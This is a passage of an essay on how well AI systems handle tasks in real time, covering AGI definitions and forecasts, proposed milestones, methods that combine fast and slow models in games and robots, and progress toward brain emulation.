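Ngo explained in reply to a comment that the time limit in "1-second AGI" applies only to the human, and the AI can take any amount of time. An AI that needed an hour to work out that a glass was about to fall off a table could count as a 1-second AGI, even though the glass would already have fallen.

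The $t$ in t-AGI therefore measures difficulty, as METR's time horizon does. A live task also has a deadline for each response, which can vary separately from difficulty. Driving to another city may take five hours, but the driver has to make many of the decisions within a second or so.

A short decision can also depend on years of learning. One commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that a chess grandmaster with one second to think would easily beat GPT-4. The commenter had also once spent a month or two helping to design a new kind of laser sensor, and afterwards could immediately list the effects of any change to the design. Ngo replied that it is unfair to compare an AI with an expert on questions the expert has already studied for months, and that the months of study are the real task. That is reasonable for a scale of task lengths. But live work is full of quick decisions that draw on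 long experience, like the fire lieutenant's order to leave the burning house, and an AI working beside experts would need to match what they have learned as well as their speed.

### How Ngo's predictions for 2025 fared

Ngo also listed things he thought neural networks would probably be able to do by the end of 2025. The broadest was beating any human at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. That didn't happen. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model still failed almost completely at games that typically take people a few minutes.

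He was closer to the truth when he predicted that AI would design, program and distribute whole apps, except the most complex ones. *hurtling through 2026* mentions visual novels (games told through text and pictures) whose sellers describe them as almost entirely AI-made. Its author suspects that most needed more human guidance than a one-paragraph request.

Ngo was more accurate about what the best people would still do better, which included carrying out a plan reliably over several days and making scientific breakthroughs. METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was only about 12 hours. In 2025 models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but *hurtling through 2026* notes that they all failed problem 6. Some of his other predictions, such as better peer review and award-winning short stories, are hard to score because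 there is no agreed test.

In the comments, Ngo guessed that $t$ would grow tenfold every year and a half. Starting from one second in 2023, that gives

$$t = 10^{(\text{year} - 2023)/1.5} \text{ seconds},$$

or 100 seconds in 2026 and nearly three hours in 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected progress to speed up as AI took over more AI research. He guessed 2,000 seconds for 2026.

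METR's 12-hour figure is about 43,000 seconds, far beyond both guesses, but it isn't a value of $t$. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, and a model has to succeed only half the time, whereas a t-AGI has to beat most experts at most kinds of task. When METR was reporting 12 hours, the best models were still failing the short ARC-AGI-3 games. The choice of tasks could therefore change the estimate of $t$ by a factor of a hundred.

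### Speed as a tenth of the score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does test an AI's speed. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities, and awards up to 10 points for each of ten abilities. Speed is one of the ten, alongside abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and memory.

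The speed score comes from ten small tests worth one point each. They cover searching for a target, comparing items, reading, writing, arithmetic, reacting to one signal, choosing between responses, noticing a small difference, judging which of two things is larger, and moving a mouse. In one example, the AI listens to someone talking and says "beep" whenever it hears the letter Q. The AI earns each point if it is at least as fast as an average well-educated adult, and any unnecessary thinking counts towards its time.

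GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored 3 out of 10 for speed, with points for reading, writing and arithmetic. Their total scores were 27 and 57, so none of the improvement came from speed. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) add in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 was slower than people at some tasks involving sound, images or using a computer, and that it sometimes reasoned at length about simple questions. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, expects ordinary engineering to fix this. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores for only these two models in August 2026.

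The speed tests use easy questions, so full marks for speed wouldn't show that an AI can think well in real time. An AI could answer easy questions quickly and hard ones slowly, get full marks for both speed and reasoning, and still lose a live debate to a quick-witted person. Holding a conversation without long delays or constant interruptions adds only one more point, as part of the hearing score.

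The total also lets other abilities make up for slowness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that it is an ordinary average. If $s_i$ is the percentage score for ability $i$, the total is

$$S = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i.$$

If GPT-5's speed score fell from 30% to zero, its total would drop only from 57 to 54. An AI that failed every speed test could still score 90.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for a different reason. He argues that an AI that can't store long-term memories lacks something essential to intelligence, while one that is merely slow doesn't. He may be right about general intelligence, but speed matters more in a ten-minute debate. A debater can win even if they forget everything overnight, but they will lose the audience if they need a minute for each sentence. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend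 reporting all ten scores, because the total can hide a serious weakness.

### Six milestones for live performance

Neither scale ranks live tasks, so the order below is only a proposal. It starts with contests that AI has largely won and ends with contests that nobody has held.

Fixing the pass conditions beforehand helps, since people often lose interest in a milestone once a machine reaches it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4.5 barely made the news when it passed the Turing test in 2025. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* recommends conditions that are clear, easy to judge and close to the real task. Researchers once used chess as a substitute for general reasoning, but chess programs won by searching. The conditions should also exclude flukes, such as a book published in 1984 that attracted interest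 only because a program called Racter had written it.

| Milestone | Pass condition | Latest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live game with machine reflexes | Beats the world's best over a long series of the full game | OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 champions 2–0 in 2019 | The full game and a longer series |
| Live game with human limits | Does the same with a person's view, reactions and aim, after opponents have practised against it | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players in 2019 | A win over the very best, using only the screen |
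| Short text chat | Practised judges can't tell it from a person in 15 minutes, and it persuades as well as a champion debater at the same pace | Judges picked GPT-5 over the person in 59% of games, and slowed AI tied with coached debaters | Practised judges, and one system that passes both parts |
| Live speech | Wins over as many listeners as a champion in a spoken debate with interruptions | Quick turn-taking in tests with recordings | A live opponent, and a measure of reasoning in speech |
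| Unfamiliar live game | Starts winning as soon as the fastest human learners do, within ten minutes and under human limits | 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which waits for the player, but 9% on other new games at normal speed | A live test against talented players |
| Hours of live work | Does as well as the experts beside it over full shifts in several jobs, without special training for any | Wins in programming finals lasting several hours | A test in which the work changes while the AI thinks |

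The last milestone could be much harder than the table suggests. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks imagines a robot that looks after an elderly man at home for ten or twenty years. It has to make split-second decisions while helping him out of bed, and work out what he means as he starts to lose words. Brooks's other example, an AI that plans the first dialysis ward ever built, needs no body and can take its time, so a very capable AI could pass that test and still fail at work in real time.

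### Why the order may not hold

Waymo's driverless cars have covered millions of miles with a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. They use sensors that no person has, and they only drive, so the last milestone requires several jobs. But they show that a specialised machine can do live work for hours before any general AI has mastered unfamiliar live games.

How fast the surroundings change could also alter the order of the milestones. A slow model could probably manage a greenhouse for a day long before it could cope with a new shooting game.

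Some milestones may go unmet because nobody arranges the contest. Grok and T1 don't appear to have played their proposed match, and companies can earn more from AI that talks well than from AI that plays StarCraft within the limits of human hands. AI could therefore reach the milestone for live speech before the one for live games under human limits, even if speech is harder.

AI also changes the work it joins. *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes this problem in online job markets, where AI takes the easier jobs once it can do them, leaving only the jobs it can't do. The same could happen in an emergency call centre. If AI took the routine calls, any comparison based on the remaining calls would make it look weak, however much it had improved.

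### How long AI takes to cross the human range

The dates also depend on how quickly an AI goes from beginner to champion level. AI Impacts, a research group, measured this for several skills in 2020.

| Skill | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any person | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner | Better than any person | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | Better than any person | Over 30 years |
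| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 21 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The draughts and image figures come from AI Impacts (2020), and the Go figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). The figure for StarCraft, the only one of these tasks done in real time, comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

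AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) shows how rough these dates can be. The period starts in 1957 with a program rated about 800, a figure taken from a graph with no stated source. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, above Garry Kasparov's record of 2,851. AI Impacts didn't use Deep Blue's win in 1997, because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating.

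On those figures, chess programs gained about 43 points a year on average. At that rate, they would have taken about 40 years to go from beginner to grandmaster, but only another eight to cross the range that matters for talented humans, from grandmaster to Kasparov's level.

Katja Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, argued from such cases that general AI would probably also cross the human range slowly. General ability combines many skills, and if each crosses gradually at a different time, the combination shouldn't cross much faster. She also gave reasons it might cross faster. For example, each doubling of computing power made chess programs only 30 to 60 points stronger, while doubling a person's brain size might add about 300.

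She reached 300 in steps. A doubling is about seven standard deviations of brain size. Brain size has a correlation of about a third with intelligence, so that would mean roughly two standard deviations of intelligence. A standard deviation of chess skill is about 300 points, and if intelligence explains half of the variation in skill,

$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 300 = 300 \text{ points}.$$

Grace calls each correlation problematic. The estimate also assumes that larger brains cause the difference, and it extends the pattern to a brain size that no healthy person has.

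Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, expects AI to go quickly from the level of an average person to that of Einstein. Scott Alexander explains Yudkowsky's reasoning in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. The gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, whether measured by neurons or by the evolution it took. So if AI took ten years to go from mouse to chimpanzee, it might later go from average person to Einstein in a day.

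Alexander had found this convincing until he saw Grace's data, and he looked for ways to reconcile the two. One possibility was that human brains are badly suited to chess, so most people play far below what their brains could in principle do. That wouldn't explain driving, which suits the brain well, because driverless cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers when he wrote. Another possibility was that an AI can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its overall results stay in the human range for years. This fits live games, where a program may aim perfectly and plan badly.

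He also considered that the human range might really be enormous. A simpler explanation, from a comment on Grace's post, is that champions may differ from beginners mostly in training rather than general intelligence. If so, a chess program needs decades of improvement to make up for a champion's years of practice, but a general AI could still cross the range of human intelligence quickly. Unfamiliar tasks would then be a better test than chess.

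Results from recent language models fall between the two positions. In about six months, models went from almost total failure on ARC-AGI-3 to needing fewer actions than a typical successful newcomer, though with a harness that preserved more of their memory. That is much faster than any crossing AI Impacts measured, but it doesn't show how long it takes to get from ordinary to exceptional human performance. The AtCoder finals include exceptional people, and OpenAI's system went from second place to a clear win in the heuristic final within a year, but it was already near the top when it started.

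On other skills, models were still below the range in 2025. Khoja and Hiscott report results from SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning on which people average 88.9%. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 43.8%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 70.8%. At that rate, models would have needed about ten more months to reach the human average. A percentage score has a ceiling, so it can't show how much better the best people are than the average. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes the opposite gap in older records. Researchers had compared some programs only with experts, which made it hard to say when those programs had passed ordinary people.

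The recent results count against a crossing that takes decades, at least for general models. They don't support a crossing in days either, since the steps that can be dated took months or a year. In all of these recent tests, the problem stayed the same while the AI worked on it.

### Forecasts and what they require

The forecasting site Metaculus has two prominent questions about AGI. Its July 2026 list of questions gave August 2028 as the date for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game from the screen with at most the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

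The second question includes a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask hard questions to try to unmask the machine. Participants can send pictures and audio files as well as text. This test is tougher than a 15-minute chat, but sending a recording is easier than speaking live because the sender can prepare it first. The system must also assemble a model car and score highly on knowledge and programming tests.

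*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used a more demanding definition of AGI, under which the AI must do better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). The definition doesn't mention live performance but seems to require it, since these occupations include interpreting and air traffic control.

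*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey AI Impacts published in 2024, asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The survey also asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Doing every task seems to include doing every occupation, so the 69-year gap shows how much the answer depends on the wording.

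The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts AI that speeds up AI research. *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario, gave a rough median of 2028 for a superhuman programmer. *2025 in AI predictions* records a later estimate from Eli Lifland, one of the project's researchers. With every setting at his median, the project's model gave May 2031 for an automated programmer and March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress in METR's measurements ran at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected trajectory from the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace on the project's published graph, which contained an error.

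Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on the AGI definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. To score above 95%, a model would have to pass at least six of the ten speed tests, twice as many as GPT-5 passes.

| Forecast | What it covers | 50% date | Live performance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Text chat, exams and an old video game | 2028 | Text chat, with limited practice for the game |
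| Khoja | Over 95% on the AGI definition | 2028 | Quick responses to simple tasks |
| Lifland | Automated programming | 2031 | None |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Two-hour chat, robotics and exams | 2032 | Messages, including audio files |
| AI Impacts' survey | Every task | 2047 | All live tasks, by implication |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Live occupations, by implication |

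Near-term AI forecasts have often been too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* reviewed a collection of predictions about that year and found that most had overestimated AI. In 2024, for instance, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The post warns that people who make bold predictions about the next year or two are more likely to expect a lot from AI. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

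None of these forecasts gives a separate date for live speech, unfamiliar live games or hours of live work. Aggarwal and Welleck's games provide a rough estimate for unfamiliar games, since Astra did about as well as one researcher only when the games ran 16 times slower. Closing that gap through speed alone would require model speed to double four times, which would take four years if models of the same quality became twice as fast every year. Matching a talented player would probably take longer, because the researcher was not one.

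## Closing the gap by joining fast reactions to slow reasoning

Developers can close that gap without waiting for faster models. They can have a quick model choose each move while a slower one reasons, or they can train a single model to judge how long to think. Either way, the system has to decide whether another second of thought is worthwhile, as every player of a live game does.

### When to stop thinking

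Suppose a player has already found a reasonable action $a$ and could take it at time $t$. Thinking for another $\delta$ seconds may lead to a better action $a'$, but the world will have moved on by then. Write $V_t(a)$ for the result the player can expect if $a$ takes effect at time $t$. More thought is worth having only if

$$E\left[V_{t+\delta}(a') - V_{t+\delta}(a)\right] > V_t(a) - E\left[V_{t+\delta}(a)\right].$$

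The left side is how much the thinking improves the decision, and the right side is how much the original action loses by waiting. In a take-home exam the right side is zero, so any thought that is likely to help is worth having. In a video game about crossing a road, a player's route may have a 70% chance of success. If another second of thought would raise that chance by 15 points, the player should keep thinking when the moving traffic would lower it by 10 points in that time, but go when it would lower it by 20.

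The inequality is a version of a rule that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning means reasoning about how to reason. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives their value of computation, for a player with beliefs $b$ who is considering a computation $c$, as

$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = E\left[\max_{a'} E[U(a') \mid b'] - \max_{a} E[U(a) \mid b]\right] - \text{cost}(c),$$

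where $U$ is how good the outcome is and $b'$ is what the player will believe after the computation. If no computation has a positive value, the player should stop thinking and act.

In a live task, the difficult part is setting the penalty for time spent thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the same penalty for every step of thought, which suits a problem that doesn't change while the system thinks. In a live task the penalty needs to vary with the situation, because an extra second of thought that is harmless on an empty road could cause a crash when a lorry is just ahead.

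A fixed plan for how to spend thinking time can also be worse than one that responds to what the thinking turns up. Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, in *Trading Plan Cost for Timeliness in Situated Temporal Planning*, study a planner that may miss the 9:00 bus while it is still working out whether to take it. In one of their examples, the planner has time to work on two of three possible plans, and having no plan at all costs 100. The first plan would cost nothing but has only a 10% chance of being ready in time. The second would cost 10 and has a 50% chance, and the third would cost 15 and is certain to be ready. The planner should start with the second. If that succeeds, it can gamble the remaining time on the first, and if not, it should settle for the third. The expected cost is

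$$0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 15 = 12,$$

while the best fixed order costs 12.5.

Shperberg and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is intractable in general, so they use a rule of thumb. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) adds that perfect metareasoning would often do worse than none, because working out how long to think also takes time.

Stopping early is useful only if the player already has an answer. An anytime algorithm has one ready whenever someone interrupts it, and its answers tend to improve the longer it runs. In *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, Zilberstein (1996) surveys ways to control systems built from several such algorithms, for problems where finding the best answer is impossible or would take too much computation. Reasoning models mostly don't work this way. In the test described earlier, DeepSeek's R1 had usually not named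 a move when researchers cut it off at a token limit.

### A planner and a fast actor side by side

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* proposes AgileThinker, a design that lets a fast model use a slower model's unfinished reasoning. R1, the planner, reasons about the state of the game at one moment for as long as it needs, while the game moves on. DeepSeek's V3, which answers directly, is the fast actor. Near the end of each step, it reads the current state of the game and whatever R1 has written so far, then picks one move. V3's prompt includes a warning that R1's notes may be out of date and an instruction to treat them as advice.

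The notes can help because parts of them stay true. In one game of Snake, R1 worked out that eating the nearest apple would lead to a crash. R1 was too slow to act on this itself, but the fast actor read the warning in time and headed for a safer apple.

The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on games of medium difficulty. The slow clock allowed 32,000 tokens per step and the fast clock 4,000. The fast actor on its own scored the same on both clocks because it always finished in time.

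| Game | Fast actor alone | Planner alone, slow → fast clock | AgileThinker, slow → fast clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.29 | 0.96 → 0.12 | 0.94 → 0.62 |
| Snake | 0.48 | 0.96 → 0.02 | 0.83 → 0.42 |
| Overcooked | 0.38 | 0.84 → 0.02 | 0.91 → 0.71 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.92 → 0.05 | 0.90 → 0.58 |

AgileThinker kept nearly two thirds of its score as the clock sped up, while the planner alone lost almost all of its score. Running two models uses more computing than running one, so the researchers also had the two take turns within the same total number of tokens as a single model. AgileThinker still beat either model alone in all three games, so the extra computing explains only a small part of its lead.

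AgileThinker's main weakness is that the planner's advice can go stale. On the fast clock in Snake, the fast actor did better without the planner. Apples appear and vanish in that game, so advice probably goes out of date sooner than in Overcooked, where the kitchen layout stays the same. The planner also no longer helped when a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, filled both roles on hard games. With 4,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker averaged 0.39 and the fast actor alone averaged 0.42.

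Someone also has to decide in advance how much of each step the fast actor gets. When a step lasted 8,000 tokens, the combined system did best when the fast actor got about 5,000 in Freeway and about 2,000 in the other two games. The design relies on reading the planner's private reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't make available in full. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fast actor could see only the planner's finished plans. On the fast clock in Freeway, that version scored 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the fast actor alone and 0.05 for the planner alone.

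AgileThinker also kept its lead when the researchers timed the games in minutes instead of tokens, but each step lasted six minutes, 540 times as long as a step in RealtimeBench's version of Snake. Planning alongside play helped at that pace, but the test doesn't show that it would help at the speed people play.

### Instructions written between games

Pan and colleagues used the slow model only between games. In their method, TORSI, a slow teacher studies a fast student's mistakes and writes instructions for the student to follow in later games. The teacher, GPT-6.1-sol, played better than the student, Jev, when the clock was paused but worse when it was running.

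In each round, Jev first plays ten practice tasks in each type of game on the live clock. The teacher looks through the recordings for mistakes, then returns to saved moments from those games, with the clock paused or slowed, and tries other moves. It uses the results to draft instructions. Jev tests these at live speed, because advice that works on a paused clock may be useless if it comes half a second late, and the teacher revises the draft based on the results. Finally, Jev plays ten separate tasks with the new instructions, which replace the old ones only if its average score rises. The reported scores come from another ten tasks that aren't used in any of these steps.

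The instructions are short and practical. In Mario, Jev learned to release the jump button before starting another jump, and in Snake, to keep an escape route rather than chase food into a dead end.

After two rounds, Jev's average score on the live clock had risen from 13.51 to 24.19 out of 100, with gains in all six games. The second round's instructions for Mario and Temple made Jev worse in the validation tasks, so Jev kept the first round's instructions for those games. The teacher had averaged 43.9 with the clock paused, so TORSI closed about a third of the gap between Jev's starting score and the teacher's. The whole process cost $24.39 in fees for the two models.

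Practice mattered more than advice alone. When the teacher wrote instructions only from recordings of failures, Jev averaged 13.1, slightly below its original score. The average rose to 14.1 when only the teacher practiced, by trying other moves, and stayed at 13.1 when only the student practiced, by testing the drafts. With both kinds of practice, Jev reached 19.4 after one round. Pan and colleagues didn't give each version the same amount of practice, so some of the difference may come from the extra attempts.

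They then gave Jev's instructions, unchanged, to other models.

| Game | Jev | StartLux 4B | StartLux 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 21.8 → 25.0 | 19.7 → 22.2 | 14.5 → 16.9 |
| Snake | 15.0 → 26.6 | 21.5 → 21.8 | 2.4 → 19.5 |
| Tetris | 17.7 → 27.8 | 7.9 → 13.0 | 33.1 → 24.1 |
| Temple | 10.9 → 24.9 | 2.0 → 64.5 | 37.2 → 35.3 |
| River | 8.6 → 24.9 | 11.3 → 16.0 | 3.4 → 14.4 |
| Bird | 7.1 → 16.0 | 10.8 → 12.8 | 9.2 → 12.4 |
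| Average | 13.5 → 24.2 | 12.2 → 25.1 | 16.6 → 20.4 |

StartLux 4B's average doubled, but most of the gain came from Temple. Its average across the other five games rose only from 14.3 to 17.2. StartLux 27B got worse at Tetris, where it had been much better than Jev, perhaps because rules written for a weak player can hold back a stronger one. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model, improved only from 5.95 to 7.30.

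These tests all used the same six types of game, so they don't show whether the instructions would help in a new type. TORSI moves the slow thinking to before the game, much as chess networks that play without search learned from programs that search. That works only if the teacher can rehearse, and a negotiator can't return to a saved moment in a conversation and try a different reply on the same person.

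### Training one model to watch the clock

Schneider and colleagues tried to teach one model to decide when to stop thinking. They argue that AgileThinker's fixed division between thinking and acting can't suit every moment, as the bus example also shows. Their method, real-time reasoning training, uses reinforcement learning.

Three changes adapt this to a live clock. During training, the game moves on after the model has written a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen a move. A model that thinks for too long while a car approaches therefore gets hit and earns less. The harness also inserts each new state of the game into the model's train of thought as it happens, so the model can notice that a car has moved and change its mind halfway through. And the clock starts slow and gradually speeds up. It begins at $\Delta_0 = 1{,}600$ tokens per step, and every 40 rounds of training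 the step gets shorter by a constant proportion, until it reaches the target $\Delta_{\text{end}}$ after 640 rounds:

$$\Delta_n = \Delta_0\,\rho^{\lfloor n/40 \rfloor}, \qquad \rho = \left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{end}}}{\Delta_0}\right)^{40/640}.$$

For a target of 50 tokens, $\rho$ is about 0.81, so each cut shortens the step by roughly a fifth.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on Snake and on Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road full of moving cars. They kept back one of each game's four variants to test the model on rules it had not practised. In Frogger's held-back variant, the frog had to cross the road and return to its starting square. They compared the result with the same model trained with the clock paused, and with a version called S1 that had a fixed limit on its thinking before each move.

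| Training | Won at 400 tokens per step | Won at 50 | Lost through a bad move at 50 | Lost through delay at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused clock | 49% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed limit (S1) | 97% | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| Real-time reasoning training | 95% | 69% | 12% | 19% |

The model trained on a paused clock never made a bad move in this test, but on the fastest clock a car always hit it while it was thinking. S1 always moved in time, but its moves were usually bad. The model trained in real time made both kinds of mistake, but far fewer in total. With 400 tokens per step it had no advantage over S1, which suggests that judging when to stop thinking matters mainly when time is short.

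Across the unpractised variants of both games and all the speeds tested, the model with real-time training earned 83% of the available reward and S1 earned 61%. The paper's headline leads of 33% and 55% are larger because those comparisons exclude S1, which also trained under time limits.

In Snake, most of the improvement came from training with the clock running, which raised the score on practised variants from 0.02 to 0.55 at the fastest clock speed. Inserting new observations added 0.05, and gradually speeding up the clock added another 0.25. On the unpractised variant, those last two changes together added only 0.08, so some of what the model had learned about playing fast didn't carry over even to a new version of the same game.

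The researchers also tested AgileThinker, which averaged only 18% on the unpractised variants. But they built it from their small model trained with the clock paused, while the original AgileThinker used two much larger models. The low score is better evidence that the design needs capable models than that it doesn't work.

At 100 tokens a second, a step of 50 tokens lasts half a second, so these games run at roughly human speed. But the boards are tiny, with 60 squares in Frogger and 80 in Snake, and no people played for comparison. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small model on simple two-dimensional games and measured time in tokens. The training schedule also ended at the target speed, so the results don't show how well a model trained for one speed would play if the game suddenly sped up.

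### Two speeds in a robot

Robots need a similar division because a limb needs new commands far more often than a large model can supply them. Nvidia's GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoid robots, has a slower part that interprets camera images and spoken or written instructions about 10 times a second, and a faster part that turns that interpretation into 120 movement commands a second. The slower part passes on its interpretation of the scene and the task as numbers rather than written orders, and the developers trained the two parts together so that the faster one could use those numbers.

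If someone moves a cup while the robot is reaching for it, the faster part can keep the arm moving smoothly while the slower part processes the change. GR00T N1 produces its 120 commands a second in batches of 16, each covering about 133 milliseconds. A robot that finished each batch before looking again could follow a slightly outdated plan, as a language model does in Snake, though for a much shorter time.

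The "slow" part of this robot is still very fast compared with a reasoning model. In a tenth of a second, a model that writes 100 tokens a second could write only ten. GR00T N1 shows that a model that interprets a scene can guide one that moves the limbs, but it doesn't show how to fit minutes of careful reasoning into a live task. A robot that had to diagnose a leaking washing machine would probably need a third, slower layer.

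The other two methods are harder to use on physical robots because TORSI's teacher needs to return to saved moments, and real-time reasoning training needs to slow the world down at first. A simulator allows both, but what a robot learns there is useful only to the extent that the simulator matches real floors, cups and people.

### Whether this amounts to a gradual path

These designs make gradual progress plausible because each one improves live play without fully solving the problem. They could also work together: a model with real-time training could be the fast player, while a planner assists it during the game and a teacher reviews its mistakes afterwards. None of the three studies tested this combination, and the gains might not add up, since a model that already reasons well under time pressure has less need of a planner.

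AgileThinker's fastest test allowed 4,000 tokens per step in 2025, and real-time reasoning training reached 50 in November 2026. These results don't yet form a trend, because the games, models and scoring were all different, and part of the eightyfold difference comes from choosing simpler games.

To establish a trend, researchers would have to run successive systems on the same live games and report both live and paused scores. If the live score rises while the paused score stays high, the system is getting better at using its judgement in time. The gap can also close because the paused score falls, which would mean only that the system has become hasty. A comparison with people would make the trend easier to interpret. GPT-6 Astra matched one researcher on new games only when they ran about 16 times slower. On a steady path, that factor would fall to 8, then 4, then 1, and talented players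 would eventually replace the researcher as the standard for comparison.

The games would also have to be new each time, and some should include opponents who change their plans in response to the AI. TORSI's instructions came from rehearsing the same types of game, and real-time reasoning training has worked only on variants of games the model had practised. A larger model might generalise better, but it would usually write more slowly, so progress with a 4-billion-parameter model doesn't guarantee similar progress with one that reasons as well as an expert.

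## Copying the brain in stages: what has been mapped and modelled

The human brain already combines fast reactions with slow reasoning, so another possible route is to copy it. A whole brain emulation would be a computer model that copies one brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described how to build one in a 2008 roadmap, when the idea was still largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) assesses how far researchers have come since then with five species, from a worm with about 300 neurons to humans with 86 billion. Researchers start with small brains because they can measure them more completely and learn which details a working copy needs.

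### Simulation and emulation

Following the 2008 roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between simulating a brain and emulating it. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by any method. An emulation does so through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the project, says large language models are in a sense brain simulators.

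Nobody yet knows how much detail a brain model needs. Copying the neurons and their connections may be enough, or a faithful copy may also need hormones, individual proteins and the other cells that surround neurons. The report's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires a model at minimum to include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections, distinguish between types of neuron and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. To count as "whole brain", a model needs 95% of the neurons under the web edition, up from 90% in the original report. A model that meets all these conditions is only a candidate for a brain emulation, because it could still behave nothing like the animal.

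### From a living brain to a working model

Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses, mostly by releasing chemicals. Many neurons do this when they fire a spike, a brief electrical pulse. To copy a brain, researchers start by recording these signals in a living animal. The most common method for recording many neurons at once is calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when they are active. A microscope can follow tens of thousands of neurons this way, but usually at only 1 to 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to catch every spike. Electrodes can time a spike to the millisecond but record only hundreds or a few thousand neurons. Researchers can also give neurons light-sensitive proteins and switch them on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics.

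The next step destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. The thinnest fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the images need a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres.

Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. People correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. In 2018 a team tracing neurons in a fly's brain needed an average of 11.2 hours per neuron. A few years later, better software had cut the proofreading time to 19 minutes.

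The modellers must then estimate what each connection does, including whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron and how strongly. The simplest models built from these estimates treat each neuron as a single point with one voltage, while detailed ones divide it into many compartments and calculate the flow of charged particles through each.

The model also needs a body, usually a simulated one, so that its movements change what it senses next. Finally, researchers compare the model with the animal. They can check whether it predicts brain activity that they didn't use to build it and behaves the same way, and whether silencing a neuron has the same effect in both.

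No species has been through the whole procedure. This is how far researchers had got with each by 2025:

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half | Crawl towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% | Reproduce a few circuits and reflexes |
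| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Large parts of the brain, often without separating single neurons | Predict signals for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million | Reproduce some activity in patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 with a single probe | Run at human scale with estimated wiring |

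### Why nobody has emulated the worm

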